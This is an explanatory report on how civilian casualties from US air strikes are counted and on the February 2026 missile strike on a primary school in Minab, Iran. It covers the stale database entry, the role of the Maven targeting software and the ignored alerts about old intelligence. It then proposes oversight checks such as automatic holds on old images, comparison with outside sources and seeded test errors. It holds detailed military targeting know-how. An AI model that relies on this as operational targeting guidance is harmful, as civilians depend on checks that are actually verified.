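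The newspaper's reporters also visited more than 100 casualty sites. Misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of the incidents they examined, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. In the military's files, the figure was 4 percent of cases. The reporters did not choose their sites at random, so neither percentage is a reliable rate for the whole war. The gap is still a reason to distrust any ranking of causes based only on official files, because a reviewer who never learns who lived in a house cannot discover that it was the wrong target.

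Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal had earlier used a better design for *The Uncounted* (2017), a New York Times Magazine article. They started from places that had been bombed, whether or not anyone had complained, and visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq. About one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. The Spokesman-Review traces the Pentagon's civilian-protection program to this article.

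That result also affects how to read McNeal's figure that fewer than 1 percent of pre-planned CENTCOM operations caused civilian casualties. The two numbers cover different operations, so they do not directly contradict each other. However, if McNeal's figure came from the military's own count of harm, any harm the military missed would make it too low.

### Comparing official and independent counts

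The Pentagon acknowledged that US operations killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025, as Hunke, Karlshoej-Pedersen and Zahn (2026) report in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*. The Advocate attributes all of those casualties to the air campaign in Yemen that spring. Airwars recorded reports of at least 224 civilian deaths in the campaign, so the official death toll is about two-thirds of the independent one.

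This is much closer agreement than in Iraq, but two very deadly strikes account for most of the 153 deaths. If Airwars and the Pentagon agreed on the toll of those two, the Pentagon's figure for the other strikes would be at most about half of Airwars'. The agreement would then be best on the incidents hardest to overlook.

Airwars's figures can also be wrong, because monitoring groups depend heavily on local reports, which can count the same victim twice or describe a fighter as a civilian. The military has strike logs and video that outsiders lack. Comparing both sides' records of each incident would show whether they disagree about where a bomb fell, how many people died or who the dead were.

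The definition of a civilian can affect a casualty figure more than how the deaths are counted. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's figure for 2025 excludes everyone killed in US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The Intercept, which regards the people on those boats as civilians, puts the number killed since the strikes began at more than 220.

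Counts of harm also depend on who fired the weapon. The Department of Defense includes harm from US aircraft even when a multinational staff planned the strike. Anyone auditing a planning tool would also need to count harm from strikes that Americans planned but allied aircraft carried out. At Hawija, for example, Dutch aircraft carried out a strike for which Americans had estimated the collateral damage.

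### Why "no casualties reported" does not mean none

Selection bias arises when the cases that enter a record differ systematically from those left out. Aerial video shows people being killed in the open far more often than people being killed inside buildings, so a record that relies on video will underrepresent indoor deaths.

In a hypothetical set of 100 strikes, 20 harmed civilians. The victims were outdoors in 8 of those strikes and inside buildings in the other 12. Reviewers using video find 6 of the outdoor cases and 1 of the indoor cases. Investigators who visit every site find 18 of the 20.

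| Type of review | Harmful strikes found | Strikes with no harm recorded | Harmful strikes among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Video only | 7 | 93 | 13 (14%) |
| Site visits | 18 | 82 | 2 (2%) |

Before any review, each strike had a 20 percent chance of having harmed civilians. A video review that finds nothing lowers this only to 14 percent, but a site visit that finds nothing lowers it to about 2 percent. A database that stores both results as "0 casualties" loses that difference. It should record "searched and found none" separately from "not known", along with the method of any search.

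Most of the harmful strikes hit people in buildings, but six of the seven recorded cases happened outdoors. A command relying on these records might therefore spend its money on spotting pedestrians, and a model trained on them would underestimate the risk to people in houses.

In May 2026 Admiral Cooper said that CENTCOM knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions used against Iran. The number of investigations is very weak evidence of how many civilians the munitions harmed. Cooper also said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept reports that by July Airwars had recorded hundreds of civilian-casualty incidents in Iran since the war began.

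### Checking estimates against outcomes

Calibration compares predictions with results over many cases. A single strike cannot show whether an estimate of two casualties was sound, because chance affects who is at home. But if the estimate is two for each of 100 strikes, the average number of casualties should be close to two.

It helps to group strikes by the size of the casualty estimate. In this invented record of 200 strikes, the predicted and actual totals are both 200 casualties.

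| Estimate before the strike | Strikes | Average estimate | Average actual casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 to 5 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| More than 5 | 10 | 12 | 6 |

The US procedure could plausibly produce estimates that match actual casualties in total but are too high for some strikes and too low for others. It rounds up radii and assumes high population densities, which raises estimates where the analyst knows about the civilians. Displaced families, hidden explosives and misidentified targets lead to casualties where the estimate was zero. People who call the method conservative and people who say it misses civilians could therefore both be right about different strikes. A command that found this pattern could relax its most cautious assumptions and examine its zero-casualty estimates more closely.

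Poor investigation distorts the comparison, which is dangerous because it can make the estimates look too high. If reviewers find only 70 of 200 actual casualties, an accurate estimate will look almost three times too high, and the command may conclude that it can be less careful.

Staff are more likely to go ahead with a strike when the estimated harm is low, and some estimates are low only by mistake. A method that is right on average across all proposed strikes will therefore tend to underestimate harm in the strikes that a force carries out. Tests on proposed targets alone would not reveal this bias.

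A fair comparison should also include both injuries and deaths, and use the nighttime figure for a night attack. It should count harm to people in a misidentified target separately, because better population tables would not have prevented it.

The US military does not appear to have published a comparison of this kind. Its method uses observations from combat, but data on how far a bomb's fragments travel cannot be used to check whether staff correctly predicted how many people were nearby. Garlasco recalled no such check in Iraq in 2003, and The New York Times reported in 2021 that officials admitted they had not analyzed their casualty assessments in aggregate. Classified work may exist, though the center's study of the Yemen campaign was qualitative. A defense official told The Intercept that the center was "boxed out" when it tried to examine the strikes themselves.

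The canceled database could have made calibration easier. Its developers had finished three of five planned test releases before funding stopped, including standardized incident reports and storage. The database would still have needed a link from each incident to the original estimate, and entries for strikes that nobody had complained about.

Commands also lack a shared vocabulary for uncertainty. The 2022 action plan required the Joint Staff to standardize the terms that operations and intelligence staff use for levels of certainty. The DoD Inspector General judged that the Joint Staff's response might not meet the plan's intent, and the Joint Staff disagreed. If one analyst uses "probable" to mean 60 percent certain and another uses it to mean 90 percent, nobody can later check whether targets labeled "probable" were genuine as often as the term implied.

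A command could estimate how much harm its ordinary reviews miss by investigating a random sample of a few hundred strikes, including many with no reported harm. Investigators would examine each strike thoroughly through site visits, interviews and commercial imagery. They would have to keep sites they cannot reach in the sample and record the harm there as unknown, because replacing them with easier sites would bring back selection bias.

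### What the record can say about AI

The best-documented strikes, from Hawija in 2015 to Kabul in 2021, cannot be used to test today's targeting software because they happened before the Maven Smart System included language models. The assessments that Airwars reviewed do not examine software, and the Pentagon has not released its inquiry into the Minab school strike.

The older cases are still useful for choosing what to test, but they can't show whether AI has made the same failures more or less common.

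Finding out whether AI-assisted strikes harm civilians more often than conventionally planned ones would require many strikes and a record of which tool each one used. If 1 percent of conventionally planned strikes harmed civilians and 2 percent of AI-assisted ones did, researchers would need about 2,300 strikes of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If reviews found only 35 percent of the harmful strikes, as in the video example, they would need about 6,700 of each. In principle, the Iran campaign was large enough for such a comparison. Researchers would also have to account for commands using the tools on different kinds of target.

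The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence built a prototype AI assistant that analyzes data about the civilian environment. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent. Several Army units have asked for access. A defense official told The Intercept that a related tool, built with the Maven Smart System, gave civilians a "better layer of protection".

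A staff that can use the assistant to describe a neighborhood in three hours might do so for targets it would otherwise have skipped. The assistant describes who and what is in an area during an operation, but it does not investigate whether a strike killed anyone. The time it saves does not show how accurate it is. The department stopped work on its database of civilian harm while the center was developing the assistant, so there are fewer recorded outcomes to check the assistant's assessments against.

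## The Minab school strike, step by step

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, a town in the southern province of Hormozgan. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public evidence about the cause comes mainly from unnamed officials and investigators outside the US government. Most of the officials say US records still listed the building as a military site years after it had become a school. The officials disagree about how much the Maven Smart System contributed.

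### The school and the attack

The school stood on the inner edge of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). It had once been part of the naval base there. The Washington Post used satellite images to date the separation, in an article The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. A wall divided the school from the base starting in 2015, the school had a separate entrance by early 2016, and an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. More walls went up in 2022 around what is now a medical clinic.

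Air strikes across Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time on a Saturday, a school day in Iran, according to US officials cited in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The provincial governor said the school was struck an hour later. Abdollah Karyanipak told the Post that he arrived at about 11:20 to collect two sons, after the school had begun telephoning parents, and was waiting at the front door when the first missile struck. Both boys died. A local media organization with government ties was present at the interview. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran puts the attack between 10:30 and 11:30, which is compatible with either account.

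The UN investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighboring naval base, according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (YAC News, 2026), an article on an advocacy site that quotes their findings. The first missile hit the school's lower floor. Shortly afterward, the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved.

Amnesty International could not speak directly to witnesses or victims' families because the Iranian authorities had shut down the internet. Amnesty instead used 28 videos, 30 photographs, official statements and interviews with three people outside Iran who knew the situation in Minab.

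### Who fired the missiles

President Trump first blamed Iran, later said he was not certain, and then promised to accept the Pentagon's findings, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*. Evidence about the weapon contradicts his first statement. Eight munitions experts told the Post that a video of the attack appeared to show a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires and that neither Iran nor Israel has.

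On 5 March, Reuters reported that US investigators also thought US forces were probably responsible. Six days later, Reuters (2026) added that outdated targeting data might be the reason. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that it was expected to take months and to include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike.

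Israel's military said it had found no connection between its forces and the attack, but that does not show where the target came from. Many of the locations on the campaign's target lists came from Israeli intelligence, and the Post could not establish whether the school was one of them.

### How many people died

Published death tolls range from 150 to 182, partly because some count only children. In March, Iranian officials in Geneva said 168 children had died (Al-Monitor, 2026). By July, Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by the California television station KEYT. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the UN mission's lower count, from September.

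| When | Reported deaths | Who gave the figure | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 150 students | Iran's ambassador | Reuters |
| 11 March | At least 165 civilians | No origin given | OPB |
| 11 March | At least 175 people | Iranian state media | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 16 March | 168 children | Iranian officials in Geneva | Al-Monitor |
| July | At least 168 people | Information sent to the UN, not a final count | EconoTimes |
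| July | 168 children and 14 adults | Iranian state media | KEYT |
| September | 157 people, including 123 children | UN mission | EconoTimes |

The number 168 appears both as a count of children and as a count of everyone killed, so someone may have dropped or added a word when repeating it. The UN mission's total is 25 below the one Iranian state media gave in July. It includes 45 fewer children but 20 more adults, so the two lists must differ on who was killed as well as how many.

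The UN mission's figure is the best available because it is recent and its investigators answer to neither government. YAC News gives "at least 156" from the same report, but the difference is trivial. A list of names would allow a firmer figure, and Airwars spent months compiling one, with ages, from open sources (Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). Anyone with a different list could compare the two person by person.

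### The note that never reached the database

In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed that a building in Minab, which US records described as an Iranian naval facility, was now an elementary school. The analyst recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. According to The Decoder, that tool had no link to the official target database, and the information never reached the commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the database.

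The repeated reviews are the most troubling part. One missed note could be bad luck, but several reviews that left the entry unchanged suggest that reviewers were checking the record against itself, or that whoever noticed the discrepancy had no easy way to correct it.

It is also unclear whose job it was to make the correction. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the office responsible for this site was probably either CENTCOM's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The same person thought the number of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts.

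The officials who spoke to reporters described the wrong label differently. One told the Post that the building was on the target list as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area but could not say whether the missiles had missed the depot or US officials had mistaken the school for it. The Decoder and EconoTimes describe a naval or Revolutionary Guard facility. Each label would have a different function code, but a search for schools would not have found the building under any of them.

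### The age of the images

According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That is about 28 times the 90-day limit in the 2015 instruction.

The age of the picture cannot be the whole explanation, though. An image seven years old in February 2026 would date from about early 2019, when the wall, the separate entrances and the play area were already in place. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, adds that a 2018 satellite image already showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. If the reported age is right, planners had a picture of a school and either did not look at it closely or accepted the database's description of what they saw. If the picture was older, it may have shown an undivided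 naval base.

The clinic helps separate these possibilities. Its walls date from 2022, so no image from 2019 could have shown them. Whether the planners treated the clinic as a separate site would therefore indicate how current their information was.

A current image would still have been useful. In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) explains that a reviewer who had outdated information and did not compare current images with older ones had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Public sources were even easier to check, and a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

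### Whether anyone vetted the target

US doctrine includes target vetting, in which intelligence staff check whether the information behind a target is accurate. The Decoder describes vetting as optional. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it began vetting for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

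Three people familiar with vetting were less confident when they spoke to the Post. The United States had been preparing targets in Iran for decades, and the three said older ones might not have been rechecked, given the speed and scale of the operation. Planners had also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack.

Reviewers could have vetted the building and still passed it if they relied on the same database entry. An investigator would therefore need to know both whether vetting took place and what else the reviewers looked at.

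The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored the alerts for "expediency". The sources said this contributed directly to the strike. If much of the Iran list was as old as the Minab entry, the alerts may have appeared on a large share of targets, and users would have found it hard to tell which alerts mattered. That might explain why people ignored them, but it would not excuse launching missiles at sites that nobody had rechecked.

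### The strike against the 2015 procedure

The next table compares press reports about Minab with the steps of the 2015 instruction. That edition was no longer current in February 2026, so a mismatch shows a departure from the published method but does not prove that anyone broke the rules then in force. The entries on Maven come mostly from EconoTimes' summary of Bloomberg's investigation. Those on post-strike review come from The Jerusalem Post's account of CNN's reporting, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

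| Step | 2015 instruction | Press reports on Minab | AI tools | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Establish, to the command's standard, that this is the intended military target | Planners took the school for a military site | Maven recommended the site, according to Bloomberg's sources | Who identified it, and from what evidence |
| Function code | Record what the site does; 49610 means a primary or secondary school | The database still listed a military facility | No report that AI checked the code | Which code it had, and whether the school had its own entry |
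| No-strike check | Compare the target with the latest no-strike list | No account of a check | No report of AI use | Whether any list included the school |
| Age of imagery | 90 days, or 180 with a waiver | About seven years | Alerts in the targeting platform warned of old intelligence; it is unclear whether AI produced them | Whether staff had newer images |
| Hazard area | Search around the target for civilian and protected objects, including unlisted ones | No account of a search | No report of AI use | Whether staff noticed the clinic |
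| Casualty estimate | Calculate casualties if the lower levels give no acceptable result, or if the type of target requires it | No account of an estimate | No report of AI use | The figure, if there was one, and whom it covered |
| Approval | The commander weighs harm against advantage and refers the strike upward if the estimate exceeds the cutoff | A three-star commander usually approves, or someone higher for sensitive targets | Maven ranked targets and cut hours of work on target lists to minutes | Who approved this strike, and how closely they looked |
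| Post-strike review | Not a step of the estimate; the wider targeting cycle ends with an assessment | Two stages within a week; no order for the third by early July | AI tools evaluated strikes in this campaign; no report on this one | The findings |

No public source describes the middle steps of the procedure, from the no-strike check to the casualty estimate. Staff may have followed the instruction exactly in those steps. If they recorded the school building as the target, the estimate could have been accurate for every neighboring house and still left out everyone who died in the school.

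If the record had shown a school, planners could also have dropped the target or waited for dark, when the casualty estimate would probably have been close to zero. For a naval building, the time of day would have seemed to matter much less. An early check was even more important because the weapon was a cruise missile, which has no crew who might see children in the yard and hold fire.

### Semafor's sources in March

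The first detailed account of AI's role largely cleared AI of blame. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists long before a war. They said the compound was a deliberate target, probably from a list that CENTCOM had built up over decades and that military lawyers had scrutinized. They said AI tools mainly help to find unknown or moving targets.

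They also said that human reviewers have a last chance to catch a mistake like this when they recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, the reviewers can ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. Nobody could say whether anyone asked for one at Minab.

The New York Times (2026) had reported a similar view a week earlier. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from a human error common in wartime.

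Albergotti goes further and says AI would be unlikely to make this error, because software can take in far more information than people can. That may be true of a system connected to recent images and public listings and told to look for contradictions. The claim is weaker for the software in use that morning, which, if the later reports are right, was part of the process and did not prevent the strike.

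The Post's reporting from the same month already cast some doubt on the view that AI had little to do with fixed targets. It described Maven suggesting targets for the Iran operation, giving their precise coordinates and ranking them by importance. However, a former senior defense official warned the Post against concluding that Maven was involved in the school strike, and said it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list.

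### Bloomberg's investigation in September

Officials involved in the unreleased internal review told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on Maven were to blame. They said the site entered the process still labeled as a military site, and Maven then included it among the recommended targets for the first day. No civilian-harm specialist examined the site before the strike.

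Some CENTCOM staff had too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, according to EconoTimes. *Удар США по школе в Иране* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary for the Ukrainian outlet Focus, reports that some also expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. That expectation is the more dangerous of the two, because it makes the absence of a warning seem like evidence that the intelligence is sound. One Pentagon official told Bloomberg that they had been confident in their intelligence, and that Minab showed one should never be too confident.

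These sources were closer to the evidence than Semafor's, and they spoke six months later, when investigators had finished many of their interviews. Their account of what happened inside CENTCOM is therefore more credible, but they are not necessarily neutral. Officials may prefer to blame a contractor's software or another office's staff cuts, just as former officers and people close to the industry may prefer to blame analysts. The headline of Erfan's summary, that the Pentagon blames AI, is an overstatement, because the sources listed AI as one cause among several and the Pentagon has not publicly endorsed any of this.

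### Palantir's answer

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

The first statement is about responsibility, and it can be true even if the tool contributed to the strike. A program that ranks a wrong entry from a government database for attack is working as designed. It can still make the error more likely to lead to an attack, for example by putting the site on a short list that looks as if someone has checked it.

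After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. Erfan treats this as a fix for the gap that investigators described. The change shows that Palantir considered such a check feasible. It is weaker evidence about blame, since companies often add safeguards after an accident whether or not their product caused it. It would be more revealing to know what CENTCOM's staff had been told to expect from Maven before the war, but no public account covers that.

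### The UN mission's findings

The UN mission's September report covered both the war and Iran's crackdown on protesters. The mission interviewed 73 people for the whole report, so that total is a poor guide to how many knew about Minab. It also used satellite images, videos and munitions analysis. Its main factual finding was that the school building "was the intended point of impact" and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on something else.

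The finding concerns where US forces aimed, not what they believed was there, so it is not an accusation that they set out to kill children. It fits well with the account of a mistaken record. It rules out the possibility, still open in the Post's March article, that the missiles had missed an arms depot.

The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime. That standard is lower than the one for a criminal conviction. Summaries differ on which crime it meant. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), which reprints the UN's own news service, and YAC News both say it was launching indiscriminate attacks. EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The sources better support indiscriminate attacks. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in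 Iran* (2026) reports that the finding also covered a second strike that day, on a sports center in Lamerd.

The legal question is whether a mistake of this kind can be a crime. After the Kunduz hospital strike, the US military held that unintentional failures were not war crimes. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Crootof (2026) likewise argues that nobody should be criminally liable where nobody acted willfully, and regards this as a gap that leaves the victims of accidents without a remedy. The UN investigators, however, said US forces had acted recklessly, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). If CNN's report of ignored warnings is accurate, it would support the investigators, because it is harder to claim an honest mistake after setting aside repeated warnings about old intelligence.

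Hegseth suggested another defense in March, alleging that Iran was firing missiles from schools. When reporters asked for evidence, his office referred them back to the same remarks. No published account reports weapons in the Minab school. The Post notes that the school may still have had ties to the Revolutionary Guard's navy, but whether a school is a military objective depends on how it is used, not who runs it.

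### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon gave the formal investigation to a general from outside CENTCOM, who submitted findings to the command in April. A defense official told CNN that the delay since then was because the causes needed further examination, as the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes.

The ordinary intelligence review also stalled. The first two stages of the battle damage assessment were complete within a week, but as of early July nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts, usually from DIA, examine all the available information about a strike. One source told CNN that the third stage could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claims about their success. The first explanation would justify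 a delay, but it became less convincing once the investigator had submitted findings.

Secrecy also had a practical drawback. CENTCOM restricted the interviews to a few officers while commanders were still attacking targets in Iran. If the cause was an old database entry, other commanders needed to know quickly, because their own target lists could contain similar errors.

Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

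### Which steps failed, and what the argument over AI turns on

The officials cited by Semafor, CNN and Bloomberg disagree about Maven but describe the same failure in identification. Someone had recorded a school as a military site, the record used for targeting was out of date, and no review before the launch corrected it. The UN mission's finding about the aimpoint supports this account. It is unknown whether the later steps of the estimate also failed.

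Crootof concludes that the Pentagon's decision-making process was at fault whether or not AI was involved. The evidence supports this, since the error predates Maven's part in the war and people had missed it for years. But the evidence doesn't show what the software changed, and the remedy depends on that. If Maven only repeated the database entry for a site that planners would have attacked anyway, correcting the database matters most. If Maven moved the site onto the first day's target list, or led staff to skip a check, the next wrong entry could lead to a similar strike even after this one is corrected.

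Nobody has claimed that software launched the missiles. Cooper said in March that humans always make the final decision, and the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed this was true of Minab. Their statements don't resolve the dispute, because a person can make the final decision based on a list that nobody has checked.

The accounts conflict most sharply over warnings. Bloomberg's sources say staff waited for Maven to flag bad intelligence, but it did not. CNN's sources say alerts did appear and senior officials ignored them. Both could be true if the alerts concerned only the age of a record, while the staff expected the software to detect that its contents were wrong. The two accounts could also be about different programs. Bloomberg's account implies that the tool needs a better check, while CNN's implies that the command needs a rule that stops a strike until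 someone has answered the alert.

Ordinary records could settle this: the date the site first joined a target list, Maven's ranking of it, any alert attached to it, the name of whoever dismissed the alert, and the time each reviewer spent on the file. Investigators have already interviewed service members involved in the strike and may have most of these records.

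## Oversight that would catch errors

The school in Minab stayed in US records as a military site through several reviews, so one more review of the same kind would probably not have saved it. An extra control is worth having if it catches errors that existing checks miss and takes no more time and staff than a command will accept.

### Stops for old images and unverified records

CNN's sources said that Pentagon software had warned users about old intelligence before the strike and that senior officials ignored the warnings. An automatic stop, unlike a warning, keeps a target out of the approval queue until someone supplies newer evidence or a named officer signs a waiver.

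Software could enforce the 2015 instruction's 90-day limit on the age of imagery. If press reports about the age of the Minab images are right, that check would have put the target on hold.

Records are harder, because the software needs the date when someone last confirmed what a building was for, and the 2015 instruction doesn't require that date in a no-strike entry. The software could instead use the date of the newest evidence from outside the database, such as an image that an analyst has examined for signs of civilian use. That would be better than the date of the last review. At Minab, analysts reviewed the building several times after 2019 without correcting the entry, and each review would have made the entry look recently confirmed.

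This kind of stop catches only old information. If an analyst mistakes a school for a barracks in last week's photograph, the target still passes.

The staff time required depends on the age of the target list. If 300 of 1,000 targets are over the limit and each takes 30 minutes to clear, staff need 150 hours. If nearly all of them are over the limit, commanders will be tempted to sign waivers in bulk, and the stop will work no better than the warnings did. An auditor can detect bulk signing by counting the waivers each officer signed per hour.

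In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson criticizes the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Such a rule could not have saved the children in Minab, because it would take effect only after the harm, but it might protect people at other sites with equally old records. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so pausing all use of it would have interrupted most of the campaign. A narrower rule could suspend strikes only on targets that share the suspected fault.

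### Sources outside the target database

The Minab school was easy to identify from public sources. *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation reprinted by The Business Standard, describes its website and years of online activity. Maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013, according to visual investigations cited by ProPublica. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope that automatically checking targets against services such as Google Maps will flag contradictions for a person to examine.

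Even a mediocre comparison could be worth making. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets, 5 are schools or clinics mislabeled as military. Software that catches 80 percent of these errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other targets would produce about 54 flags, 4 of them correct. Reviewing the flagged targets at 30 minutes each would take 27 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list.

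Public maps will miss a clinic that opened last month, an unmapped village school, or families sheltering in a warehouse. An enemy could also add a false school to a public map to protect a barracks. A flag should therefore send the target to a person instead of automatically deleting it.

Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source. Whether that source shares a record with the original nomination matters more than whether it uses AI. The target database is a non-AI source, so unless the bill's full text also requires independence, a commander could have met the requirement by looking up the Minab entry and finding a military facility.

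Defense One argues that CENTCOM generated targets faster than people could verify them against data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which specializes in imagery and maps. That data would be a good outside check if someone examined recent images. But speed only partly explains the error, because the wrong entry had gone uncorrected for years before the war.

### When two checks miss the same errors

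A command might assume that two good checks make a very good one. If each check misses 10 percent of errors and the misses are independent, the two together miss 1 percent. If they fail on the same cases, they miss 10 percent, and the second check has added nothing. In general:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

The table applies this to 1,000 wrong targets. Each check alone misses 100 of them.

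| How the misses overlap | Wrong targets that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| Independent | 10 |
| Half of each check's misses come from the same outdated records, and the rest are independent | About 53 |
| Identical | 100 |

The middle case is the most realistic for two reviewers who use the same database but examine other evidence separately. A third reviewer who relies on that database will also miss the errors on the 50 targets with outdated records, however careful the review. An independent map comparison would be a better addition. Even if it missed 30 percent of errors, three times the rate of the other checks, it would cut the 53 missed errors to about 16.

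Separate accuracy figures for the two checks cannot show how many errors would pass both. To measure that, testers have to run the same errors through both checks.

### A second estimate made before seeing the tool's

An analyst can record an estimate from the original evidence before the software displays its own, so that the tool's figure doesn't anchor the analyst's judgment. If the analyst writes down nine and the tool shows two, someone should find out why rather than average the figures, which would hide the disagreement.

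The same method works for identification. The analyst has to say what the building is from images without the label "command post".

This control catches mistakes that people can find in the evidence but would be less likely to notice after seeing the tool's answer. It misses errors in inputs that the analyst and the tool share. If both use the same outdated population table, their estimates may agree exactly and still be wrong.

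The experimental support is indirect. In the aircraft and robot experiments, participants gave an answer before they saw any advice, and some still switched to a wrong answer after seeing it. Recording a first answer should therefore be paired with a rule for handling disagreement. For example, a third analyst could examine any case where the estimates differ by more than a factor of two or fall on opposite sides of an approval limit.

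Having analysts make a second estimate for every target would roughly double their work. Checking a random sample of 100 out of 1,000 targets would take 50 hours at 30 minutes each. If 1 percent of the tool's estimates are badly wrong, that sample has a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. The sample does little to catch errors in the other 900 estimates, so a command could also require a second estimate whenever the tool predicts zero casualties in a built-up area.

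### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that testers place in the material to measure how often reviewers catch it. Airport security software does this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags. In a targeting cell, testers might label a school as military, or remove a clinic from the map while leaving it visible in the image. The second kind measures errors of omission, for which the experiments on reviewers provide the least evidence.

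A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence. A reviewer who misses 10 percent of errors still has about a 4 percent chance of catching all 30 in a test, because 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times is 0.04. A reviewer who misses 5 percent has a 21 percent chance. When reviewers miss none of n seeded errors, the highest miss rate that fits the result at 95 percent confidence is:

highest miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

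| Seeded errors | Missed | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

These figures apply to errors like those in the test. If only 10 of the 300 are hidden schools, a perfect score still allows a miss rate of about 26 percent for that type of error. The test should also include many sound targets, to measure how often reviewers reject them and because people may look harder when half the cases are wrong.

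Reviewers would need 150 hours to check 300 seeded cases at 30 minutes each. A command that handles 1,000 targets a day could spread the seeded cases over 30 days if they made up 1 percent of the total. A reviewer may approve a false target, which must never reach a crew. Testers can avoid this risk by using archived targets on a separate system, but reviewers will then know they are being tested and may do better than usual. If a command uses live queues, a second system has to block every seeded case from release, whatever the reviewer decides.

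Seeding finds only the kinds of mistake that testers think of. It also protects nobody until the command acts on the results.

### How many people the checks require

Reviewing 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each takes 500 hours, which is about 42 people working one 12-hour shift each. Two separate reviews of each target would take 84 people. These figures leave out breaks and any time for investigating what reviewers find.

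CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had ten people before the cuts and one after. The team was never meant to review every target. If it had reviewed 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, ten people dividing the work would have had about 7 minutes for each target, and one person would have had 43 seconds.

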